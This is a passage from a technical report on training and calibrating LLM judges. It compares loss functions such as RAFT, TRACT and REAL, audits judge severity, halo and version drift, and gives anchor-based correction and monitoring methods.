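Ahrabian and colleagues found an average gap of about 5 points for models with under 2 billion parameters and 16 points for those with 6 billion or more. These results don't support their suggestion that the gap shrinks as models get stronger, although such a trend would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. The two studies more likely differ because of how well the preference training worked. For a small model and a few thousand examples, ratings look like the safer choice.

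Both studies tested only whether the better response scored higher. That test doesn't measure the main advantage of regression for grading, which is that the scores keep the meaning the annotators gave them. Scores from Wang and colleagues' regression model mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every response below 3. Their best preference model, a refinement of the combined one, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and no cutoff on that scale has an obvious meaning.

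### Judges that write the score as text

A reward model doesn't explain its score. A judge can do so if it writes its reasoning and then the score, as ordinary text. Developers usually train such a judge in the same way as any other language model, by making each correct next token more probable. For the score, the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the judge gives to the correct score.

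This loss ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the correct score is 5, and two judges both give it a probability of 0.6. They get the same loss even if one puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 4 and the other puts it on a score of 1.

| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Average of the possible scores | Squared error of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on 5, 0.4 on 4 | 0.51 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
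| 0.6 on 5, 0.4 on 1 | 0.51 | 3.4 | 2.56 |

Cross-entropy penalizes the two judges equally, although one is nearly right and the other is partly betting on a miss by four points.

The best-known open judges trained this way were Prometheus (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024). Their training set, the Feedback Collection, contains about 100,000 responses, each with written feedback and a score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4 gave using one of roughly 1,000 rubrics. Prometheus 2 merges a model trained on this set with a second model trained to choose the better of two responses. In results that Zhang and colleagues compiled from four test sets, the average Pearson correlation with the reference scores was 0.38 for GPT-3.5, 0.49 for the smaller Prometheus model and 0.59 for a Prometheus 2 model of the same size.

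### The expected score

A judge that writes "3" has usually given some probability to the other scores as well. Let pₖ be its probability for score *k*. Since the mean minimizes squared error, as derived earlier, the best prediction if these probabilities are right is

Σ k·pₖ,

which is the expected score.

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5. The most likely score is 3, the median is 4, and the expected score is 1.20 + 1.40 + 1.25 = 3.85.

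| Prediction | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (most likely) | 40% | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 3.85 (expected score) | 0% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 4 (median) | 35% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Predicting the expected score instead of the most likely one cuts the squared error by more than half. The median score gives the lowest absolute error, and the most likely score gives the most exact matches.

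*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach RAIL. It requires no training, only choosing an error measure and calculating the prediction that minimizes it. A program can either read the probability of each possible score directly or have the model answer several times and average the answers.

The tests of RAIL used Google's PaLM-2 models, which are now old. When the models rated how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5, RAIL lowered the typical error (root mean squared error) from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. Larger models gained less, perhaps because they put more of their probability on one answer.

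For these results, the researchers also sharpened the probabilities, in effect raising each one to the fourth power before averaging, which gives more weight to the most likely scores. In the example above, this would lower the expected score from 3.85 to 3.51. Sharpening would not have been needed if the model's own probabilities had been right and the researchers had taken enough samples.

An expected score is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) calculated expected scores for two untrained models that gave scores without reasoning first. Across the same four test sets, the average correlation was 0.551 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.247 for Mistral-7B. Using the expected score may change little when a judge has already written out its reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised Prometheus 2's correlation from 0.591 to 0.607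 and that of an untrained Qwen3-8B from 0.436 to 0.437.

### Training on the expected score

If developers are going to use the expected score, they can also train the judge on it. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called RAFT, which replaces cross-entropy with

L = (Σ k·pₖ − y)².

Cross-entropy training can provably leave large errors even when it works well. Suppose raters are evenly split between 0 and 4, and a judge has learned this split exactly. The best prediction is 2, but the judge will write either 0 or 4, which is two points off. Using the expected score, which is 2, fixes this case. But if the learned probabilities are slightly wrong, the expected score can still be off, and in the worst case the squared error grows with the square of the scale's length. This error is much less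 serious on short scales such as 1 to 5.

The losses differ in how they change the judge. A model computes each probability from an internal score called a logit, and raising a logit makes its answer more likely. Suppose the judge from the earlier example should have given a 5. The table shows how far one training step pushes each logit, up to a constant factor.

| Possible score | Current probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from RAFT |
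|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.35 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.66 |

Cross-entropy pushes down the scores 3 and 4 in proportion to their current probabilities. RAFT pushes 4 up slightly, because 4 is above the current expected score of 3.85, so giving it more weight moves the average closer to 5.

RAFT has a weakness because it trains only the probability-weighted average of the scores. If the correct score is 3, a judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has a loss of zero. Lukasik and colleagues prove that the method can reach the best prediction by putting probability on only the lowest and highest scores. After such training, a probability of 0.5 on a score of 5 may not mean that the response has an even chance of deserving a 5, so these probabilities aren't a reliable way to find cases where the judge is unsure.

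The developer also has to choose which numbers to average. *RELISH* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of regression head, tests RAFT using the whole numbers in each dataset's range, 0 to 5 for one dataset and 1 to 5 for another. Following the original method, it doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If a judge put 10% of its probability on words that aren't scores, an expected score of 3.85 would drop to about 3.5. Training can correct for this, but someone applying the formula to a model without this training should rescale the probabilities first.

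Like a regression head, RAFT computes a score from the model's internal numbers and is trained with squared error. A regression head has to learn its weights from scratch, while RAFT averages the possible scores, such as 3 and 4, weighting each by the probability the model already gives that number. Lukasik and colleagues report that RAFT did better than regression heads across several datasets and models.

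Cross-entropy isn't always worse, though. *Decoding-Based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) found that models trained with it to write numbers did as well as regression heads on standard regression tasks. With enough data, a model trained with cross-entropy learns how often each answer occurs, so the average of its predicted distribution is also correct. Cross-entropy also preserves the full distribution, which RAFT can lose.

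### TRACT: adding reasoning

RAFT, as Lukasik and colleagues describe it, predicts a score immediately. TRACT has the judge write its reasoning before giving a score, and trains it in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learns from reasoning and scores written by GPT-4. The loss adds the two parts together:

L = λ(Σ k·pₖ − y)² − log p(reasoning and score),

where the pₖ are now the probabilities after the reasoning, and λ sets the weight of the squared error. Chiang and colleagues mostly set it to 1.

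This leaves a mismatch, because in use the judge will read its own reasoning instead of GPT-4's. On the training data, the first-stage model's typical error was 0.12 when given GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it wrote its own. The second stage therefore uses the first-stage model to write new reasoning for every training example. The researchers replace the scores it gives with the original ones, then train a fresh copy of the starting model on this data with the same loss. The final judge's error was 0.45 whether it was given the new training reasoning or wrote its own.

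The table shows average Pearson correlations on four test sets, with Mistral-7B as the starting model.

| Training | Score used | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no reasoning | Written score | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy, with reasoning | Written score | 0.557 |
| RAFT, no reasoning | Expected score | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Both stages, but with cross-entropy in the second | Expected score | 0.617 |
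| TRACT | Expected score | 0.650 |

RAFT, which doesn't use reasoning, achieves most of TRACT's improvement over standard training. It reached 0.623, and adding reasoning raised this by only 0.027. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACT's gain over RAFT was 0.033. TRACT is also slower because it writes a paragraph before each score, so RAFT may be the better choice for someone who is grading millions of responses and doesn't need explanations.

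Training only on GPT-4's reasoning, without the second stage, did worse than RAFT. Starting the second stage from the first-stage model instead of a fresh copy gave a correlation of only 0.515. For the judge trained with cross-entropy in the second stage, the correlation was 0.617 using the expected score and 0.521 using the score it wrote.

Averaging several written scores from a standard judge also approximates an expected score. Chiang and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap with TRACT, but TRACT with one sample still beat the same starting model with standard training and several samples.

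### REAL: learning from trial and error

TRACT treats all the reasoning from its first stage as equally good, including reasoning that led to a wrong score. Zhang and colleagues' REAL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A standard version of reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the judge's score matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so a slightly wrong score gets the same reward as a very wrong one.

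REAL bases the reward on the expected score. After the judge writes reasoning *c*, the reward is

R(c) = −(ŷ(c) − y)² + λ log p(y | c),

where ŷ(c) is the expected score after that reasoning. The second term rewards probability on the correct score itself. Suppose the correct score is 5, and two pieces of reasoning both lead the judge to write 5, but with expected scores of 4.99 and 4.70. Standard training rewards them equally, while REAL favours the first.

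This reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, which complicates the training. If π(c) is the chance that the judge writes reasoning *c*, the average reward is Σ π(c)R(c). Training changes both factors, so by the product rule its gradient (the direction that raises the reward fastest) is

Σ π(c) [R(c) ∇log π(c) + ∇R(c)].

The first part makes reasoning that leads to accurate scores more likely. The second makes the score that follows from a given piece of reasoning more accurate. Standard reinforcement learning has only the first part, because its reward doesn't depend on the judge's probabilities. The judge writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each response, and the first part compares each one's reward with the average of the other 15.

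Zhang and colleagues tried several rewards on Mistral-7B. The table gives average correlations on the same four test sets. TRACT scores slightly lower here than in its own paper because this is a separate run.

| Reward | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None (TRACT, the starting point) | 0.632 |
| 1 for an exact match | 0.641 |
| Squared error of the most likely score | 0.634 |
| Probability of the correct score (an earlier method, JEPO) | 0.663 |
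| Squared error of the expected score | 0.660 |
| The last two combined (REAL) | 0.679 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that REAL accounts for the distance between scores, but this table suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. JEPO's reward ignores distance and did about as well as squared error alone. Both rewards use the judge's probabilities, and both beat the rewards that use only its chosen score. The probabilities probably help because they still distinguish good reasoning from better reasoning once most of the judge's chosen scores are right.

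The second part of the gradient also added little. Its mathematically derived weight is 1, but the researchers used 0.01, and removing it lowered the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.673.

### Squared error and correlation

REAL trains on squared error but reports its main results as correlations. A correlation is computed over a whole set of responses, so it can't be used directly as the reward for a single response. Zhang and colleagues justify using squared error instead by citing the lemma mentioned at the start of this report, that predicting *m*, the mean of the correct score given the evidence, gives both the lowest expected squared error and the highest correlation.

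The proof is short. A prediction ŷ depends only on the evidence, so the part of *y* that the evidence can't explain is unrelated to it, and Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, m). It follows that

Corr(ŷ, y) = Corr(ŷ, m) × SD(m)/SD(y).

The last factor doesn't depend on the judge, so the correlation is highest when Corr(ŷ, m) is 1. This happens when ŷ equals *m* or any a·m + b with *a* positive.

The lemma describes a perfect predictor, but a real judge can improve on one of the two goals while getting worse on the other. With the second part of the gradient at its full weight of 1, the correlation was 0.667 and the typical error was 0.935 points. Lowering the weight to 0.01 raised the correlation to 0.679 but also raised the error to 0.968. Zhang and colleagues chose the lower weight. Someone who needs accurate scores on a fixed scale, such as for a pass mark, might prefer the full weight. With both settings,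 the typical error is nearly a full point, which is large on a five-point scale.

### Results with a larger model

The largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained was Qwen3-32B. The table shows Pearson correlations on each test set, using the expected score throughout.

| Test set | Untrained | RAFT | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 0.634 | 0.854 | 0.911 |
| FLASK | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.589 |
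| Vicuna Bench | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.651 |
| MT-Bench | 0.425 | 0.611 | 0.689 |
| Average | 0.527 | 0.626 | 0.710 |

REAL did best on all four, but its lead of 0.084 over RAFT probably overstates its advantage. In this study, "RAFT" means training on GPT-4's reasoning, as in TRACT's first stage. On Mistral-7B, its results are identical to those of Chiang and colleagues' first-stage judge, with an average of 0.556, well below the 0.623 that Chiang and colleagues got from RAFT without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't run TRACT or standard reinforcement learning on the 32B model, but on Qwen3-8B, where they ran both, REAL led each by about 0.04.

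The gains also depend on the test set and the measure. On FLASK, which covers a range of skills, the untrained 32B model ranked the responses slightly better than the REAL judge (Spearman correlation of 0.604 vs. 0.586). Training may have improved the spacing of the scores there more than their order.

### What training on GPT-4's scores can teach

TRACT and REAL both trained judges on the Feedback Collection, in which GPT-4 wrote the responses, the feedback and the scores. A correlation above 0.9 on Feedback Bench, the dataset's official test set, shows that a judge can reproduce GPT-4's scores on similar material. If GPT-4 scored long responses too high, a judge that did the same would do better on this test than one that didn't.

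The other three test sets use different responses, so they are a better test of whether the training carries over. Correlations on them are much lower. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reference scores in these sets are averages of ratings from people or GPT-4, so better agreement with the scores doesn't necessarily mean better agreement with people.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this problem in RewardBench. They compared their best reward model, trained on human judgments, with Skywork-Reward, whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. Skywork-Reward led by at most 2.2 percentage points on the hard chat questions with human labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labeled by GPT-4. The two models differed in other ways, but a generally better model should have had a similar lead on both kinds of question.

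Agreement with newer judges was also low. Zhang and colleagues had their Mistral-based judge grade responses from three more recent models on 750 difficult prompts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 on only 67 to 98 of the 750, though TRACT agreed on fewer. The paper doesn't define agreement, so these counts are hard to compare with other results, but they give little reason to expect the scores of a judge trained on GPT-4's scores to match those of a newer model.

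These limits come from the training data, and the same methods would work with human scores. Few teams have 100,000 human scores, but HelpSteer2 shows that a smaller set of careful human ratings can train a strong reward model. A team that uses a judge trained on GPT-4's scores should at least test it on a few hundred human scores from its own task. The team can also use those human scores to adjust the judge's scores without retraining it.

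## Correcting a judge's severity and watching for drift

A team can improve a judge's scores without retraining the judge if it has an anchor set, which is a fixed set of responses with human scores the team trusts. The team compares the human scores with the judge's, works out a correction, and applies it to every later score. This process, usually called calibration, mainly corrects severity, a rater's steady tendency to score lower than others.

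### An audit of twelve essay judges

Much of the evidence on judges' severity comes from Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, in which twelve models from four providers each scored 2,377 essays three times. The essays were the 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English essays from four ASAP sets. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the main data.

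The judges' average scores on the Brazilian essays spanned 219 points on the 1000-point scale, although their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most severe. The human scores are uncertain because they come from unidentified graders at essay-correction websites. This makes it harder to tell how far each judge is from the right level, but it doesn't affect the spread between judges.

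The English essays give a better human benchmark because two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. The judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set, and all eleven judges in this part scored below the trained raters on every set. Eleven raters will span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

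Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Brazilian scores, more than twice the 7.8% from repeated calls. Another 15.3% came from differences between judges on particular essays or prompts, and subtracting each judge's average severity can't remove that part.

Lin's exam judges, which had official answers, barely differed in severity. This may be because an official answer shows what full marks look like, whereas the Brazilian rubric lists qualities such as command of formal Portuguese, and each judge has to decide how many mistakes separate one level from the next. Two of Sunkavalli's checks support this explanation. When the judges gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity shifted by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the English rubric also changed the order of the judges by severity (a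 Kendall correlation of only 0.56), though rewording the Portuguese one changed it little (0.89). But the two studies differ in other ways. Lin's main experiment used only two models, and Sunkavalli limited the judges' output to 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning before the score.

A judge's severity on one task does not reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient on the Brazilian essays, but its scores on the English essays were lower than the trained raters' by an average of 19% of the scale.

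Some of the preregistered hypotheses failed, including Sunkavalli's prediction that removing severity would change which judges ranked best on weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029, and chance could produce one of 0.107. Real swaps smaller than that may exist, but this test couldn't detect them. Large differences in severity clearly matter for pass marks and averages, but there is no evidence yet that they mislead someone choosing a judge by kappa.

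### Halo

Halo occurs when a judge's overall impression influences its scores for separate criteria. A judge that gives an essay's argument a high score may also mark its grammar too generously. Scores on different criteria would correlate even without halo, because good writers tend to be good at most things. Sunkavalli therefore removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality would predict, then correlated what was left. Across the twelve judges, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

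The preregistered comparison suggested that judges show more halo than trained raters, whose halo averaged 0.15 on two of the English sets. But the judges and raters had scored different essays with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli had eleven judges score those English essays on the same traits as the raters, the median judge showed less halo than the raters. On one set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and the two raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median judge had 0.37 and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The raters' figures were higher than before because the second calculation included the judges' scores, so halo values from different studies aren't comparable. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether judges show more halo than trained raters.

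Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16 on 125 Brazilian essays. Halo fell for five of the six. Lower halo makes the scores for different criteria more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

### When the judge changes

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
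|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in average score were larger than chance would produce, and they followed no pattern. One Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much more severe, so a team can't predict the correction for a new version from the last one.

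Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with people stays the same. This prediction failed too, because agreement, measured by kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases. A team that tracks kappa would notice most of these updates, but kappa doesn't show how far the scores moved or in which direction.

All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so a shift could come from the platform's software or from the model. Hosted models can also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

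### The many-facet Rasch model

Every judge in the audit scored every essay of a set, so comparing average scores is enough to measure severity. In most projects, each rater sees only some of the responses, and a low average could mean a severe rater or a weak batch. The many-facet Rasch model, which educational researchers have used since the late 1980s, separates the two, provided that enough responses have scores from several raters. It assumes that

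log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − δ_c − αⱼ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives response *i* level *k* on criterion *c*. θᵢ is the response's quality, δ_c is the criterion's difficulty, αⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching level *k* from the level below.

If one rater's severity, α, is 0.69 higher than another's, the first rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring levels are half as large, because e^0.69 is about 2. In the audit, α ranged from −0.38 for Llama 3.3 to 2.34 for Sonnet 4.6. For the same essay and criterion, Llama's odds of giving the higher mark were about 15 times as large as Sonnet's, because α differed by 2.72.

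The model assumes that a rater is equally severe on every criterion and every kind of response. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested this assumption with nine AI models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The study placed the models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. A severe rater here is less likely to call a comment hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median person.

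Their severity also depended on the question. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, every model answered yes more readily than its overall severity predicted. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models generally answered yes less readily than predicted. Correcting each model with a single number would therefore make the scores on some questions worse. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, and all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected.

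Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions, which made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds changed by a factor of 1.84. A correction is therefore valid only for the exact prompt used to measure it.

Correcting for severity also doesn't make judges struggle with the same cases as people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model separately to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 open models. It counted a case as hard if the ratings stayed far from the Rasch model's predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.15. Judges had more trouble than people rating whether a summary was faithful to the article, and less trouble rating whether it was coherent.

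Small judges and careless raters don't fully explain this. When Cong and colleagues kept only the seven largest judges and the three human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for hardness. Noise may account for part of the low figure, since three ratings give a rough measure of how hard a case is. Still, a team that has humans review only the cases people find hard would probably miss many of the cases where its judges are unstable.

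### Offsets, lines and curves

Most corrections convert a judge's score *j* into an estimate ĥ of the human score *h*. Three of them have the form

ĥ = h̄ + b(j − j̄),

where h̄ and j̄ are the average human and judge scores on the anchor set. They differ only in the slope *b*.

- A constant offset uses b = 1, so it adds the same number of points to every score.
- A linear fit uses b = r × SD(h)/SD(j), where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This slope gives the smallest squared error on the anchors.
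- Linear equating uses b = SD(h)/SD(j), which gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human ones.

Two other methods can fit curves. Quantile matching, also called equipercentile equating, replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same percentile. If 30% of the judge's scores are 500 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 600 or lower, 500 becomes 600. Isotonic regression finds the curve that never slopes downwards and has the smallest squared error. Where higher judge scores go with lower human scores, it averages the human scores involved.

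Suppose a judge gives four essays 400, 500, 600 and 700, and people give them 560, 600, 640 and 680. The judge is 70 points too severe on average and exaggerates the differences between essays. The linear fit is ĥ = 400 + 0.4j, which reproduces the human scores exactly. The table shows the root-mean-square error for these scores and for a second case in which people rank the essays slightly differently, giving 600, 560, 680 and 640.

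| Correction | Same order | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 116 |
| Offset | 67 | 92 |
| Linear fit | 0 | 36 |
| Linear equating | 0 | 40 |
| Quantile matching | 0 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 20 |

Real data resemble the second case because human scores contain errors, a judge's score varies between calls, and judges and people disagree about particular responses. No correction based only on the judge's score can fully remove these differences. Isotonic regression seems to do best, but its curve was fitted to the same four essays used to measure its error in the table, so a fair test needs new responses.

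### Results on new responses

Sunkavalli ran such a test on the Brazilian essays, using 100 as anchors and 400 others to measure the error, and repeated it with 200 random splits. The first column of results is an average over the judges. The other two columns are for one severe judge, Nova Lite, and give shares of all essays, using a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Root-mean-square error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
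|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Quantile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset achieved most of the improvement, and its error was too close to the linear method's to say which is better. Sunkavalli attributes the worse result for quantile matching to overfitting, but the formulas above suggest a simpler explanation. With the averages matched, the expected error is

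SD(h) × √(1 − r²) for a linear fit, and SD(h) × √(2(1 − r)) for linear equating.

The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' correlations with them averaged 0.515. With these values, the error should be about 154 for a linear fit and 177 for linear equating. Quantile matching, like equating, gives the judges' scores the same spread as the human scores, so its error should also be near 177 however many anchors it has. Sunkavalli calls the linear method "linear equating", but its error of 154 is what a linear fit should give.

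The linear fit has a lower squared error than equating, but minimizing that error isn't always the better goal. The fit pulls scores towards the average, and on these essays it would leave them with only about half the human spread. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 16% of the human scores lie more than one standard deviation above the average, but only about 3% of the fitted scores would lie above the same mark. With a high pass mark, nearly everyone would therefore fail. Equating keeps the overall pass rate about right and gives a higher weighted kappa, 0.515 compared with 0.42 for the fit.

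In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point scales and ranked their own version of quantile matching first. The table shows medians over their tests. The last column shows how far, on average, the scores would have to move to match the distribution of human scores.

| Correction | Mean absolute error | Exact matches | Distance between distributions |
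|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 42% | 0.36 |
| Linear fit | 0.55 | 56% | 0.36 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 57% | 0.40 |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 55% | 0.26 |

The three corrections are nearly tied on the first two measures. Quantile matching is clearly better only on the third, which is the quantity it minimizes. Isotonic regression makes the distribution slightly worse than no correction does, because it predicts averages, which bunches scores in the middle. A linear fit therefore suits individual scores, and a method that matches the spread suits pass rates or reports of how many responses reached each level.

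These corrections don't improve a judge's ranking of responses. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation with people's scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. An upward-sloping correction never reverses the order of two scores, so it can change the rank correlation only by creating new ties.

The dataset affected the results more than the choice of correction method. All the corrections did worst on BiGGen Bench, where every prompt has its own rubric, probably because one correction had to cover many different relationships between the judge's scores and people's scores. Teams should fit a separate correction for each rubric, and preferably for each criterion. With a suitable anchor set, a cheap judge can come close to an expensive one. Correction closed 84% of the gap in error between the small GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5, leaving a gap of 0.023 points, although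 a still smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, fell further behind.

### What correction leaves behind

Even after the offset, Nova Lite put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human scores. On one English set, where a second trained rater provided the comparison, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays and the median uncorrected judge wrongly failed 66%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should decide passes and fails alone, even after correction.

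Using a different judge probably wouldn't help much. The 160-point error that remains after the offset corresponds to a variance of about 25,600. Based on the audit's variance figures, only about 4,300 of this, or a sixth, comes from one judge's particular reactions and random variation. The rest comes from errors in the human scores or from disagreements with people that the judges share, since judges often agree with one another more than with people.

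One way to reach this remainder is to model the gap between judges and people. The Bridge model of Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assumes that each response has a hidden human score *z*, and that the judge's own hidden score is

βz + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a measurable feature of the response, such as its length, and its γ measures how strongly the judge reacts to that feature compared with people. Once β and γ have been estimated from human labels, the formula can be solved for *z*. Two responses with the same judge score can then get different corrections, which none of the methods above allows.

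Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, including GPT-4.1, on two benchmarks. All six gave longer responses less credit than people did. This is consistent with the common finding that judges favour long responses, because a judge can favour length but do so less than people do. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, judges also undervalued engaging responses and overvalued bold text. These are associations, so adding bold text to a response might not raise its score.

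The features added little accuracy. The model achieved most of the improvement without them, and that version needed only 20 to 320 human labels to predict human ratings better than the judges' raw outputs did. For scoring, the features may be most useful for showing what a judge gets wrong, so that someone can rewrite the rubric.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, instead predict how likely each of ten judges is to be close to the human score on a given response. They average the scores from the most promising judges, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The combined score agreed with people better than any single judge or fixed panel, but the method needs enough human scores to train a separate predictor for each judge and criterion.

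### How many anchors are needed

An offset needs few anchors. In the audit, the error fell from 191 without correction to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These results follow from the way averages behave. If the error with a perfectly known offset is σ, estimating the offset from *n* random anchors raises it to

σ√(1 + 1/n).

With σ at 159.6, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160.

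Average scores and pass rates need more anchors, because an error in the offset shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't average out. The offset's standard error is σ/√n, or about 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100. Estimating the offset to within 20 points with 95% confidence would take about 250 anchors.

A linear correction also has to estimate a slope, and a bad estimate can make the scores less accurate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which measured the angles between raters' scores, also tested rescaling with two trained judges on health questions in three Indian languages. The researchers fitted a straight line for each of four criteria, using between 5 and 160 human-scored anchors. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores on the remaining items, with the four criteria taken together.

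| Anchors | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Correcting the scores with four different lines can change their correlation with human scores, whereas a single upward-sloping line can't. With few anchors, some of the slopes were probably far off or even negative, which would explain why small anchor sets made the scores worse. Sarvam-M needed 160 anchors to do better than with no correction, and Gemma 3 never did. Both judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores before correction, which makes a slope hard to estimate. A better judge would probably need fewer anchors.

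In this study, putting human-scored examples in the prompt worked better than rescaling and raised a Sarvam-M judge's correlation to 0.184. But Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did worse than correcting the scores on their benchmarks. A team with a few dozen human scores can try both, as long as it tests them on responses it didn't use as examples or anchors.

Subasic and colleagues found that 100 to 200 anchors were enough for most methods. Stopping at 100 left the median error about 9% above its lowest value, and stopping at 200 left it 5% to 6% above. Both fixed stopping points did better than rules for detecting when the correction had stopped improving.

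Based on these results, 30 anchors are a reasonable minimum for an offset, and 100 to 200 for a line or curve. The anchors should cover the whole range of quality. A team planning a linear fit can ensure this by using the judge's scores to choose them. Using the human scores would distort the slope, because very high or low human scores are partly luck.

### A monitoring routine

The team should record the exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings its correction is based on, and choose a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. It should also save the judge's scores on the anchor set to compare with later scores.

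Whenever any of these things changes, and on a regular schedule in case the provider changes the model without notice, the judge should score the same anchors again. The team then subtracts each old score from the new one. If the differences have mean *d* and standard deviation *s* over *m* anchors, the test statistic is

t = d / (s/√m),

and a value beyond about ±2 suggests a real shift. This check needs no new human scores. It is also sensitive, because each anchor serves as its own comparison and differences in quality between anchors cancel out.

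With 20 anchors, the test detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 anchors. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *D*, a team needs roughly 8(*s*/*D*)² anchors. If *s* is 100 points and a shift of 50 would matter, it needs about 32 anchors. Tracking weighted kappa instead was less sensitive. With 20 anchors, it detected the 133-point Sonnet shift only 77% of the time.

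A team that runs this test every week at the usual 5% threshold will get two or three false alarms a year. It can use a stricter threshold or repeat the test on other anchors before acting. It should also check each criterion separately, and strong responses separately from weak ones, because opposite shifts can leave the average unchanged.

When the test shows a real shift, the team should fit a new correction before comparing new scores with old ones. In the audit, fitting a separate offset for each version on 100 essays removed, on average, the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of trials.

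The old anchors can't show whether the correction still works on new kinds of responses. If users start asking about different topics, or the model being tested changes its style, the judge may score the anchors as before and still be wrong about current responses. People should score a small random sample of recent responses from time to time. They should also rescore a few old anchors without seeing the earlier scores, since human raters can drift too.

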